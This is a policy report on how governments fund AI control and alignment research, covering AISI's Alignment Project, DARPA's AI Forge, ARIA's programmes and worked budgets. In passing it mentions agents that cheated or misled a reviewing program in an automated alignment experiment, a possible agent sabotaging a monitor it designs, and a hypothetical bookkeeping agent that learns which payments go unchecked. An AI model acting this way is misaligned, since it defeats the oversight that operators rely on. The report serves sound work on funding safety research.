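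For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas, with up to eight hours to develop each one. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven of the failures these ideas covered, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. The winning methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

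An agent cost about $4 an hour in fees for using the model, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day. These amounts exclude the cost of the chips used for training and the human labour needed to build the tests.

The contest also favoured the agents. They could try a method, look at the score and improve it, whereas the people submitted an idea once and could not revise it. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck contributed to it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and add that researchers at the leading companies might have produced stronger ideas. The experiment shows that AI can search cheaply through possible solutions when a reliable test already exists, but not that an agent could replace a research team.

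The results concern alignment, and control research may be harder to automate. Chen and colleagues suggest that future work could use agents to improve methods of monitoring other AI systems, with a benchmark to measure progress. But an agent asked to design a monitor could sabotage it by leaving a weakness that a similar system might later exploit. Even in the alignment experiment, 39 of 1,601 attempts involved cheating. Most of those agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and a few tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals.

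*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that would remain even with honest agents. Much alignment research involves judgements that nobody can check against a clear answer. Automated work could then contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and developers would wrongly believe that they had made a system safe. Irving co-wrote the paper, and Resolution now plans to automate part of its own research. It argues that mathematical theory gives researchers more ways to check an answer than experiments aimed at improving a score.

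Cheap AI agents shift research costs towards computing and checking. An agent running all year at $4 an hour would cost about $35,000, a tenth of IFP's figure for an employee. But if a researcher needed half a day to check each promising method properly, checking 1,601 methods would take about 800 working days, or more than three and a half years of one person's time, and cost nearly $1.3 million. A funder that paid only for computing would soon have more results than people could check.

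This weakens task-based estimates that assume a fixed mix of costs. IFP allows about $6 million for computing at the equipped centre, which may suit a body that mainly runs tests but looks low for one that uses agents to do research. IFP repeats the figure of at least $84 million a year in a later report on the automation of AI research. The one-third rule avoids the problem because it does not specify what to buy, but it would therefore also allow all the money to be spent on computing. Resolution's conditional $52 million adapts better because the funder can release it for people or machines as the work develops.

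The low price may also not last. Chen and colleagues used half-hour training runs and tests with quick answers. They warn that more serious failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each experiment would take longer and cost more. Waiting for AI to make research cheaper is therefore risky, especially since the same progress makes the systems that need controlling more capable.

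### A worked budget

Suppose a government sets the budget for a control research programme by starting with the tasks it wants done. It needs ten researchers to test monitoring methods, eight to work on containing agents, and twelve to build new tests and check research done by AI. At $350,000 each, these 30 people cost $10.5 million a year. Adding $4.5 million for computing and $5 million for university grants brings the total to $20 million.

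The government then looks at other funders. If a charity already supports one of the containment projects, officials can move the money planned for that project to work that needs classified information. Finally, the government compares its spending with other countries' to check for mistakes. In a $2 trillion economy, the programme would cost $10 per million dollars of GDP. That is less than half of AISI's level, but it is high for control research alone, so officials should be able to explain which tasks account for it.

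The government commits $13.5 million immediately and holds back $6.5 million, following the structure of Resolution's grant. The first part pays for 20 researchers, $2.5 million of computing and $4 million of grants. The rest becomes available when the programme has filled those 20 posts and shown that it can use more computing.

If only 15 of the 20 posts are filled after a year, the salary budget for the five empty posts is $1.75 million a year. At $4 an hour each in model fees, that money would run about 50 AI agents all year, far more than 15 people could supervise. The government would do better to offer the money to outside teams that have researchers free to check the results, or to carry the money forward until it can hire.

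## Running an open grant competition

In an open grant competition, researchers propose the projects, rather than a mission agency's managers. The Alignment Project, which AISI launched in July 2025, is a useful case because AISI published its rules, planned timetable and results. The fund took money from AI companies as well as governments. It received more than 800 applications and supported 60 of them. AISI planned a second round for summer 2026, but by August it no longer expected to hold one that year.

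### Writing the call

The AI Security Institute (AISI) built the research agenda around its two questions about control and alignment. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, it also welcomed people who were only beginning to explore these areas, because the problem might need expertise from researchers who had never considered it. A narrower call would have produced fewer weak applications, but it would mostly have reached people already in the field, which has too few researchers.

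The fund opened on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the fund offered grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million in computing credits from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and private investment for teams with a commercial idea. The smallest grants were £50,000. Universities, non-profits, start-ups and independent teams anywhere in the world could apply.

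Applicants had six weeks to apply, mostly in August, when many academics are away. AISI's partners helped publicise the call, and CIFAR advertised it to Canadian researchers within a week (Davidson, 2025, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*).

### From 800 applications to 60 grants

The first stage required little writing. Applicants had up to 500 words for the problem, 500 for the deliverables and timetable, and 200 for the budget, and they listed up to five relevant pieces of earlier work. Suppose an expression of interest of this length takes three working days to prepare and a full proposal takes 20. If all 800 applicants had written full proposals, they would have spent 16,000 working days. Using two stages reduces the total to about 4,400.

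AISI judged each submission on relevance, feasibility, innovation, the practical use of its results, and the team's ability to deliver. None of the five criteria covers whether a project might also make AI more capable, which is a serious omission because control research can have that effect. The criteria also do not cover whether someone else would fund the project. AISI did ask applicants to its smaller Challenge Fund for research that would not happen without the grant, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*.

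The timetable allowed one week for this first review. If two people spent 20 minutes each on every application, 800 applications would take 533 hours, or a full week's work for 14 people. A funder with fewer reviewers would need to allow more time.

AISI invited 101 applicants, at most 12.6 per cent of the total, to submit full proposals. Each could work for four weeks with a *research sponsor*, an expert who helped improve the plan and the budget. If a sponsor spent one day a week on each proposal, this stage would have occupied 20 people full-time, equivalent to about a fifth of AISI's technical staff. Sponsors can help applicants who have good ideas but have never written a government grant proposal. Sponsors may also become attached to the proposals they help write, so AISI gave the final assessment to a separate panel.

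Of the 101 full proposals, 60 won funding, a second-stage success rate of 59 per cent. The overall success rate was no more than 7.5 per cent, less than half of NSF's usual 18 per cent. At least 94 per cent of the rejections came at the first stage, based on about 1,200 words per proposal. A funder that wants to improve its decisions should put more effort into the first review, even though the second feels more important.

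Applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, but the winning projects were in only eight countries. That may simply reflect where specialists work. An auditor could check by comparing the success rates of established AI research centres with those of other applicants at each stage.

### The average grant and the delay

The 60 projects share £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project, which is enough to employ four or five researchers for a year at £100,000 each, including overheads. It is unclear whether the published total includes AWS's credits. If it includes £5 million of credits, the average cash grant was about £367,000.

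The AI Security Institute planned to announce its decisions between 5 and 19 November 2025, according to its *How to apply*. The public announcement came on 20 February 2026, more than 23 weeks after the September deadline, rather than the planned maximum of ten.

Some winners may have heard privately before then. Ministers made the announcement on the last day of an AI summit in India, together with £12 million of new funding, and may have held back the news for the occasion. At the average grant size, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects instead of 60. The delay may have been worthwhile if AISI used it to secure funding for the other 27, but a young researcher choosing between a grant and a company job could not easily wait three extra months.

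AISI pays grant winners monthly in arrears, after they report on their milestones, and makes advance payments only in exceptional cases. A team with a one-year grant of £450,000 spends an average of £37,500 a month. If repayment takes a month, the team needs about £75,000 of its own. A large university can cover that, but a new non-profit may not be able to. A funder could pay teams that lack the money for the first two months in advance, then recover it from the final payments.

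### What the fund bought

AISI's announcement describes three of the 60 projects. Of these, the clearest example of control research is an economics project by Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues. They are using mechanism design, the study of how rules and incentives shape behaviour, to model how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences over time and what happens when its designers choose what it remembers and forgets.

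Regularly erasing an AI agent's memory could work as a control measure. A bookkeeping agent that tries to steal from its firm can learn over several weeks which payments the staff never check. If it lost its memory each night, it would have to start again the next day. Erasing memory could therefore limit the damage from a hostile system, though it would also make an honest one less useful. The project aims to study such trade-offs between safety and capability.

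The other two are harder to classify. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is developing an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The developers train the checker to have as little *agency*, or tendency to pursue goals, as possible. This is alignment research because it aims to make the whole system safer by design, but the checker would become a control measure if an operator used it to examine the work of a different, untrusted AI system.

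Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. They hope to steer a model towards an aligned solution, so this too is alignment research, although AISI uses the phrase "practical control". Ben Van Roy, another Stanford professor, is also doing alignment research, building a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system (Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*). To find out how much of the £27 million went to control, an auditor would have to classify every winning project in this way and obtain the value of each grant.

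### Separating public money from company money

The fund's backers fall into four groups, and most have not published what they gave:

| Group | Backers | Published contribution |
|---|---|---|
| British public bodies | AISI, UK Research and Innovation, ARIA | No separate figure |
| Public funders abroad | Canadian AI Safety Institute and CIFAR, Australian AI Safety Institute | C$1 million from CIFAR |
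| Companies | OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, AWS | £5.6 million from OpenAI; up to £5 million in credits from AWS |
| Charities and investment funds | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Renaissance Philanthropy, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures | No separate figure |

Subtracting OpenAI's and CIFAR's contributions from the total leaves about £20.9 million. If the total includes AWS's credits, subtracting those too leaves £15.9 million. British taxpayers paid at most the remainder, and probably less, because it also includes whatever Microsoft, Anthropic, Australia and the charities gave.

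Company money helps mainly by funding more research. OpenAI's £5.6 million would pay for 12 projects at the average grant size. Mia Glaese, a vice-president at OpenAI, argued in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that independent teams were needed to test different assumptions and approaches. It is also arguably fair for AI companies to contribute, since they profit from the systems that create the risk.

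The second benefit is computing, worth about £83,000 per project if AWS's £5 million were split evenly. Control experiments need a lot of computing because researchers have to run an agent through the same tasks many times to learn how often a monitor misses sabotage.

Company backing has brought limited access to models. The support AISI advertised includes credits for using AI models over the internet. A team can use these to test how a released model behaves under supervision, but AISI did not offer applicants access to unreleased models or to the internal workings of commercial ones. A government that accepts company money could ask for such access as part of the deal.

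Company funding creates a conflict of interest, because a good control project may show that the company's own safeguards fail, which could drive away customers. OpenAI said its contribution would not influence which projects AISI chose, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. The fund's rules offer weaker protection than that promise, because they let each funder score applications by its own criteria and set its own grant terms. A company could therefore support only the research that suits it, without blocking any other project.

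Donors can also influence research without voting on grants. A team that hopes for more funding may avoid embarrassing a donor, and computing credits can steer researchers towards the models that the donor's service offers.

Some of the fund's advisers have ties to AI companies or grant recipients. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind. Bengio is also an adviser, and his organisation, LawZero, won a grant. The published rules give advisers no vote on individual projects, but the advisers help set the fund's direction. An auditor should ask for each adviser's declaration of interests and for evidence that Bengio took no part in the decision on LawZero.

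Companies can also support outside research without a government. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from an association of leading AI developers, names 11 recipients of more than $5 million. One of them, Apollo Research, is building monitors to catch agents that secretly work against their operators, which is control research in the narrowest sense. Since companies sometimes pay for such work themselves, a government adds most to a joint fund by choosing the projects independently.

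To protect that independence, the government should put the companies' cash into a common pool, end separate scoring by companies, and publish what each backer gives. Refusing company money altogether would be a costly alternative. The government should also be able to finish every project with its own money if a company withdraws. Covering OpenAI's share would take a reserve of up to £5.6 million.

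### The second round that did not open

In February 2026 the government and the AI Security Institute (AISI) both promised a second round that summer. By August, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". It gave no reason, and no explanation appears to have followed.

The money may have run out. In February the government described the £27 million as available for research, but by August AISI described it as already awarded. If so, a second round would have needed new contributions. AISI's planned budget also fell by £6 million in 2026/27. The fund's most prominent champion, Geoffrey Irving, was AISI's chief scientist at the launch but now leads the charity Resolution. Resolution's $160 million may have made a public fund for alignment seem less urgent, though it would be a poor reason to stop funding control research.

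AISI expects to run other academic grant programmes but has not named a successor. The Challenge Fund stopped taking applications on 1 August 2025 (Contracts Finder (2025)), and the systemic safety grants programme is also closed to new applicants. The extra £120 million that HM Treasury promised AISI in October could pay for a new competition. A tenth of that money, £12 million, would support about 27 projects at the earlier average per project.

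AISI projects last one year by default, so a team that started in March 2026 would finish in March 2027 with no new round to enter. Its leader may have to let trained researchers go just as they become productive. Unsuccessful applicants also have no chance to revise their proposals using the reviewers' comments and resubmit them. A funder should promise another round only when it has the money, or say clearly that the round depends on a future budget.

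### An earlier American competition

NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, now closed, awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects in 2023. The average award was $991,000, about 1.6 times the Alignment Project's average of roughly $603,000. Open Philanthropy, the charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, gave the programme $5 million. If all of that went to these 11 projects, NSF contributed the other $5.9 million. A charity that sells no AI models has less to lose from an awkward finding than an AI company does, but the programme would still have depended on a single donor for 46 per cent of its money.

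Most of the projects NSF announced under its call concern robots, self-driving cars, power systems or the mathematics of learning by trial and error. Only two are explicitly about AI that generates content. The project summaries mostly describe accidents in unfamiliar conditions, rather than attempts by a system to defeat its safeguards.

A Princeton project comes closest to control research. Its researchers set out to build a supervisor that watches a robot continuously and steps in when the robot is about to do something unsafe. Such a supervisor could limit harm whatever the cause, provided the robot could not disable or deceive it. Control researchers can use some of the programme's work, but counting the entire programme as control research would exaggerate American spending in the field.

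The two competitions had similar stated aims, and the wording of the calls probably explains much of the difference between them. NSF asked for safe "learning-enabled systems", a term that suits engineers who work on machines. AISI asked how to stop an AI system that is attempting to cause harm. A funder that wants control research has to describe a hostile system in the call, or it will mostly receive proposals about reliability.

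### Can AI help to choose the winners?

AI makes grant applications easier to write, so funders may soon need help reading them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could judge proposals for AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, based on questions drawn mostly from real proposals, and asked ten safety researchers to score them. The researchers first scored the proposals alone, then discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

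The final test had 92 pairs in which a researcher was confident that one proposal was clearly better. Other researchers chose the same proposal an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher 60 per cent of the time, and most of the others scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable.

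Baig and colleagues tested models on comparing proposals and found two weaknesses that would matter in a grant competition. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' estimates of which was better by as much as 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, which applicants could exploit by repeating the wording of the call.

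Suppose a funder used a model of this quality to reject applications before anyone read them. If 100 of 800 applications deserved shortlisting, and the model judged 60 per cent of both the strong and the weak ones correctly, it would reject 420 weak applications and 40 strong ones. At 40 minutes of reading per application, this would save 307 hours, worth about £18,000 at £60 an hour. That saving is far too small to justify losing 40 of the 100 best applications to a £27 million fund.

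The study also found that researchers who compared the same proposals agreed only 53 per cent of the time before discussing them. After they talked to a colleague, agreement rose to 68 per cent for judgements they held with strong confidence but stayed near chance for less confident ones. Reviewers in a real competition should therefore discuss their scores and record how sure they are.

These figures may understate what careful reviewers can do. A commenter on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers in *TASTE* had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and said that the models had used little computing and could not search the web. Still, the choice between the last project funded and the first rejected is probably close to random. A funder could draw lots among the proposals near the cutoff.

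AI does better once somebody has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts a fixed research problem and let them design a series of experiments, which a separate AI agent ran. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score, and cost about a thirtieth as much to run. But the models could see the result of each experiment before planning the next, whereas a grant reviewer has to judge the whole plan in advance.

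During the four weeks with a research sponsor, applicants could use AI to look for missing comparisons in an experiment or cheaper ways to run it, and they could reject bad advice. AI could also check registration details and budget arithmetic at the first stage, with a person confirming every rejection.

### Sizing a smaller competition

A government with $4 million a year for university grants could fund ten one-year control projects at $400,000 each. If its success rates match the Alignment Project's, it will need about 17 full proposals to fund ten, and should expect to choose those 17 from about 135 expressions of interest.

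Two reviewers who each spend 20 minutes on every expression of interest will need 12 working days between them. Research sponsors will need 68 days, at four days for each shortlisted team, and a panel of three people who each spend a day on every full proposal will need 51. The total is 131 days. If each employee costs $350,000 a year and works 220 days, the selection costs about $208,000, or 5 per cent of the grants.

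The government could save $108,000 by doing without the sponsors, but the competition would then favour applicants who already know how to write proposals. It would do better to keep the sponsors and limit the number of invitations. In the second year, it could reserve $1.6 million to extend the four most promising projects and open the other $2.4 million to new teams.

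## Using mission agencies to direct research

At a mission agency, a programme manager sets a technical goal and picks teams whose work should add up to it. The manager agrees milestones with each team and often pays as the team reaches them. If a line of research looks weak after six months, the manager can stop it and spend the money elsewhere. The Alignment Project's 60 projects, by contrast, did not have to fit together.

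DARPA has used this method on trustworthy software and AI for more than a decade. In its HACMS programme, researchers mathematically proved that parts of a computer system had no exploitable bugs. Some of those parts, including the core of an operating system, then withstood repeated attacks by a red team on real machines such as a helicopter. DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which began in 2017, studied how to make AI decisions understandable, and the later GARD programme studied defences against deliberate attempts to deceive AI systems. DARPA has also awarded $1.8 million for benchmarks of language models' robustness and accuracy, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award*. Most of this research was on robustness or reliability rather than control in the narrow sense.

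### From the AI Action Plan to AI Forge

AI Forge began with the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan named NSF and the Commerce Department's testing centre as DARPA's partners but set no budget or deadline. The centre had about $10 million a year for all its work, so it could hardly have paid for such a programme itself.

In January 2026 the organisers held a workshop for eight leading AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, and other officials. The participants agreed on a list of problems, which DARPA published on 1 June as 15 research challenges, five each for interpretability, control and robustness. DARPA hopes to show that solutions are possible, so that AI companies will invest in them. It also asked American universities what they could contribute and received nearly 130 replies.

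DARPA planned to revise the list every six months. By November the second list had nine challenges and a new field, assurance, according to *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, GovSignals' website for the programme's research forum. Three of the nine challenges concern control, including one on controlling AI systems that do research on their own. Frequent revision keeps the programme up to date with current AI models, but doctoral students who need four years to finish a thesis cannot change topics that often.

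### The five control challenges

The first control challenge is to build models that recognise when they are uncertain and, if the stakes are high, ask a person before acting. The second is to keep a verifiable record of where each part of an AI system came from. If one AI agent wrote an update for another, the operator could see which code a person had written and what had changed since the last version.

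The third challenge, secure sandboxing, includes confining an AI scientist that misbehaves and stopping an agent from carrying secrets between classified and unclassified systems. For the fourth, researchers would develop automatic ways to intervene while an agent is working. A monitor might cut off the agent's access to a tool, or alter the model's internal activity to change what the agent does. For the fifth, they would design tests that predict how an agent will behave in use, even if the agent can tell it is being tested.

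Sandboxing and automatic intervention fit the narrow definition of control best. The first challenge is mostly alignment and reliability research, and the second is mostly supply-chain security. The tests count as control research when they include an agent that is trying to deceive its operators.

Some relevant work also appears under headings other than control. For example, one of the robustness challenges is to work out how a group of agents could detect and isolate a member that an enemy had taken over.

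### How AI Forge chooses its projects

*AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA's request for information from universities, confirms the reported project size of $750,000 to $3 million or more for up to a year. DARPA expects to make several awards each year. The programme's total budget is not established.

In the first cycle, each project could cost at most $1.5 million, including salaries and overheads, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. Teams had to exclude cloud computing from that total and estimate it separately. The awards therefore omit a large part of what a project uses, so an auditor should also find out whether the government or an AI company provides the computing.

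Riverside Research, a non-profit, administers the forum. It publishes each call, passes the proposals to a Governing Council and negotiates the contracts. The council invites some teams to a pitch day and chooses the winners, who must demonstrate their results to the council after 12 months.

Each university may submit one five-page proposal per cycle, on one challenge. If all 129 institutions in the forum applied and the council funded six at the maximum price, the awards would cost $9 million and fewer than 5 per cent of applicants would succeed. The council would have far less to read than AISI, which received more than 800 applications. But much of the selection would happen inside the universities. A department with ten good ideas gets no extra entries, and its university may put forward the most senior professor instead of the best idea. Unlike applicants to the Alignment Project, unsuccessful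 teams can revise their proposals for a later cycle.

DARPA wants the forum's members to share the intellectual property from the projects, preferably under a permissive open-source licence that would let any company or government use the results. This would benefit the companies that helped choose the problems. DARPA also advertises the forum to those companies as a way to draw on university talent and gain credibility in national security.

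By November 2026, sixteen months after the Action Plan, AI Forge had a research agenda and a network of universities, but it had apparently not announced any funded projects or started any research. In August its site listed 129 institutions and no active projects. The first cycle had closed by the end of that month, so the council may still have been choosing the winners. In November the site described the second set of challenges but listed no winners from the first cycle.

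### Safeguarded AI's bet on proof

Britain's mission agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees of safety. ARIA hoped that governments and companies would then agree to use powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checked its work.

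An electricity grid shows how this might work. Engineers write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what counts as safe. The specification might allow a new control program to raise the annual probability of a blackout by at most 0.01 percentage points compared with doing nothing. An AI system then designs the control program and produces a *certificate*, a mathematical object that shows the program meets the specification. A small, trusted piece of software checks the certificate before anyone connects the program to the grid.

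Finding a certificate can take a lot of computing, but checking one is much easier, so the operators do not have to trust the AI system that found it. This is control in the narrow sense, because the checker would reject a dangerous program even if the AI system had designed it to cause harm.

The guarantee is only as good as the model and the specification. If the engineers forget that a transformer can overheat, a program with a valid proof may still burn it out. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, accepts that people will have to check these assumptions carefully and makes tools for doing so part of the research. A safe voltage is also much easier to specify than a rule that an agent must not manipulate the staff, so the method suits some kinds of harm far better than others.

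### The cancelled £18 million award

ARIA originally divided the programme into three parts: mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. For the machine-learning part, it planned to give £18 million, or 31 per cent of the budget, to a single non-profit that would develop AI systems able to use the tools. It first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals.

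ARIA cancelled the award shortly before those proposals were due. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to buy. When he told two colleagues that he would probably reject all the applicants, one asked why they did not just stop, and they cancelled the award after a call with the chief executive.

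ARIA moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools. It then cancelled a planned call for applications in fields such as energy and turned to cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, succeeded him. ARIA had also lost confidence that countries would soon agree to require gatekeepers.

The cancellation is a good example of something mission agencies can do and open competitions usually can't. Spending £18 million on abilities that companies were about to provide anyway would have been a serious waste, since the same money would pay for 40 projects at the Alignment Project's average of £450,000. Stopping cost much less. If five teams of four people spent the full three and a half months on their proposals, at £100,000 a person per year, the lost work cost about £583,000, or 3 per cent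 of the award.

The speed of the decision is harder to defend. A handful of people redirected nearly a third of a public programme because of a forecast, and ARIA's published account mentions no outside review. Dalrymple's forecast was reasonable, but a director who was wrong could have stopped good research just as quickly. A one-page record of the forecast and the evidence that would have changed the decision would let an auditor judge the decision later without delaying it.

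### What Safeguarded AI has produced

Most of the output so far is theory and early tools. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least 18 teams working on the mathematical foundations, and at least seven of their projects had closed by September 2026, though these may have finished on schedule rather than failed. Two of the funded researchers, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, published a paper in April on combining stability proofs for the parts of a system into a proof for the whole. Such methods are useful because large systems are usually too complicated to verify all at once.

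The clearest practical example is a project led by the start-up HASH. Its team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of how those chains operate, and is now working with companies to test AI tools for them. ARIA has not yet shown a fleet of AI agents verifying a critical system in everyday use, the programme's main ambition.

In ARIA's current call, teams write security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team attacks each result. ARIA reviews applications every quarter and may fund none of them, according to its *Safeguarded AI*.

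The change of direction makes the programme harder to count as control research. Using proofs to contain an untrusted agent would qualify, but using a verified firewall to keep hackers out of a water company is ordinary cyber defence. Some of the work could also make AI more capable. Dalrymple hoped that AI companies would use the open-source tools to train their next models in formal reasoning. ARIA sees this as an advantage because better models would produce more proofs, but a funder concerned with control should also weigh the possible harm.

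### Scaling Trust and agents that deal with one another

ARIA's other relevant programme, Scaling Trust, has £49.8 million for tools that let AI agents deal securely with agents they have no reason to trust. Suppose a firm's agent is buying paper from a supplier's agent and must not reveal the most the firm will pay. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) divides this task into steps, with a tool for each. One tool turns the firm's wishes into a security policy, and another negotiates rules that both agents can accept. A third designs a secure way to exchange the information, and the last reports to the firm what happened.

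ARIA plans to test these tools in an "Arena", a physical site in Britain where agents will run small organisations that trade, make payments and operate machines. Some competitors will try to run a successful organisation while others attack them. ARIA will score agents both on completing their tasks and on following their security policies, so an agent cannot win by refusing to do anything. The first prize fund is £8 million, about a sixth of the programme's budget. Winners must release their agents as open-source software to collect the money.

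Prizes let a funder pay only for success, but competitors who fail must cover their own costs. ARIA therefore also offers grants of £100,000 to £3 million for tools and basic research. In February 2026, ARIA expected the Arena to open by the last quarter of that year, but its *Scaling Trust* now gives early 2027 as the opening date.

Little of this money should be counted as funding for control research. ARIA told applicants in its question-and-answer document *Scaling Trust* (2026) that this is "not an AI safety programme" and that proposals focused too heavily on safety would be at a disadvantage. The programme mainly addresses the danger that someone else's agent will cheat or hijack a user's agent, while control research is concerned with misbehaviour by the user's own agent. The two problems can share a solution, though. For example, ARIA would fund tools for monitoring agents, and a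 good monitor might also catch an agent working against its own user.

### How the two agencies compare with open grants

| | AI Forge | ARIA's programmes | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from call to decision | Not established | 80 days planned for Scaling Trust | 98–112 days planned; 205 to the public announcement |
| Who chooses | Governing Council | Programme director, advised by experts | Separate assessment panel |
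| Who can apply | American universities and military academies | Individuals and organisations, with a preference for work in Britain | Universities, non-profits, start-ups and independent teams worldwide |
| Rights to results | Shared, preferably open source | Usually open source; some applications may be proprietary | Not established |

ARIA's planned timetable was only a few weeks shorter than AISI's. The larger difference came from the delay to AISI's public announcement, which had little to do with the choice between a mission agency and an open competition. AI Forge shows that a mission agency can also be slow, especially when it must first bring together companies, universities and more than a dozen parts of government. DARPA asked universities whether they could sign a contract within 30 days, so it may move faster once the council has chosen the winners.

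Mission agencies can take risks more easily than open competitions can. Reviewers in an open competition often compare total scores, so a proposal that scores 8 out of 10 for both originality and feasibility beats one that scores 10 for originality and 4 for feasibility. ARIA tells applicants that it expects uneven strengths, and its directors judge how a project would fit with the others. A director can therefore fund the second proposal if the rest of the programme is low-risk enough. ARIA also considers whether a proposed approach differs from what others are funding, which is not one of the Alignment Project's five criteria.

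An open competition is more likely than a mission agency to find an idea that nobody in government has thought of. An economist who wanted to study the erasure of an agent's memory could apply to the Alignment Project, but the topic might not fit any of a mission agency's challenges. ARIA partly addresses this by reserving a strand of Scaling Trust for unexpected research.

The rules on nationality differ. AI Forge's project leaders must be American citizens or permanent residents, and other foreign researchers need approval before the pitch stage. ARIA has funded teams in Italy and Estonia, though it compares foreign proposals with the best British alternative and may collect a royalty if a foreign organisation commercialises the results. Control research has so few specialists that excluding those from abroad significantly reduces the number of qualified researchers. The American rule makes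 more sense for classified work than for AI Forge, whose projects are supposed to be fundamental research that anyone can use.

ARIA depends most on one person's judgement. Its directors must justify their choices internally and step aside if they have a conflict of interest, but they still shape the entire programme. AI Forge's council reduces this risk but probably slows AI Forge down somewhat. When Dalrymple stepped down, ARIA benefited from having a deputy who already knew the teams. Any agency that gives one person this much power should appoint such a deputy from the start.

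### Does a national security purpose narrow the research?

Critics of AI Forge could point out that defence and intelligence agencies chose its problems together with AI companies. DARPA does not name hospitals, banks or consumer groups among the participants. The agencies' missions also affect the assumptions that researchers start from. In one challenge, DARPA takes the position that the benefits of AI systems that keep learning in use outweigh the risks, and asks researchers to make such systems secure. A civilian funder might ask whether a hospital should use them at all. DARPA also requires that the runtime controls not disrupt "fast-paced mission operations", although in many civilian settings it would be better to stop the agent and wait.

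DARPA argues that research on these problems can benefit the whole field, and the technical content of the challenges supports this. A sandbox that stops an agent from leaking military secrets could also stop one from leaking patients' records. The open-source requirement would let civilian developers use the results. Security agencies also tend to assume an intelligent opponent. Control research requires this assumption, and most projects in NSF's earlier safety programme lacked it.

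The objection is therefore stronger for the choice of trade-offs than for the methods. AI Forge may produce a good monitor that is tuned to keep a mission going, and a civilian agency would then have to pay for tests with different settings. Some researchers may also refuse to work for a defence agency. A government can address both problems by funding an open civilian competition alongside the mission programme. Making AI Forge the only source of public money for control research would be unwise, particularly while it has no announced projects.

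### A mission programme with numbers

Suppose a government wants a monitor that catches 95 per cent of an agent's attempts at sabotage while wrongly blocking no more than 1 per cent of its honest actions. It hires four teams for a year at $1.5 million each and sets aside $1 million for a separate red team, for a total of $7 million. Each team receives $300,000 at the start and $400,000 on reaching each of three milestones, in months four, eight and twelve.

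The first milestone is to catch 60 per cent of the attempts. Three teams reach it, but the fourth team's monitor catches only 30 per cent. The manager pays the fourth team $100,000 to write up its work and release its software, then stops the project. This leaves $1.1 million, which the manager could use to extend the best project or start a different one.

Before stopping the project, the manager should check how many attempts the red team made. A monitor that catches 60 per cent of attempts on average would still catch three or fewer out of ten in about one test in 18. Catching only 30 out of 100 would be almost impossible to explain by bad luck. Two outside experts, at $350,000 a year each, could spend two days each reviewing the evidence for about $6,400, a small price for avoiding a mistaken decision over $1.1 million.

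## Checking results and keeping the work independent

A milestone test can show whether one team's monitor works. Judging a whole programme is harder, because research may take years to produce useful results and the people who understand it best usually want it to continue. An auditor has to find out what the funding achieved and whether anyone with a stake in the findings could have changed or suppressed them.

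### What an auditor can count

Getting value from public research money is a "complex challenge", according to the National Audit Office's *Department for Science, Innovation & Technology 2024-25* (2025), an overview by Britain's public spending watchdog. New ideas have no track record, and many projects fail or lead somewhere unexpected. A funder should therefore judge its projects as a group. Five measures are available:

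| Measure | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Other specialists accepted the work | Whether anyone used it |
| Tools that AI companies adopt | Engineers find the work useful | Whether the tool stops a hostile agent |
| Flaws that testers find and companies fix before release | A particular product became safer | Flaws that nobody found, and new ones in the next model |
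| Trained researchers | The field has more people | Whether they stay in it |
| Changes in law | Officials acted on the findings | Whether the law reduced any risk |

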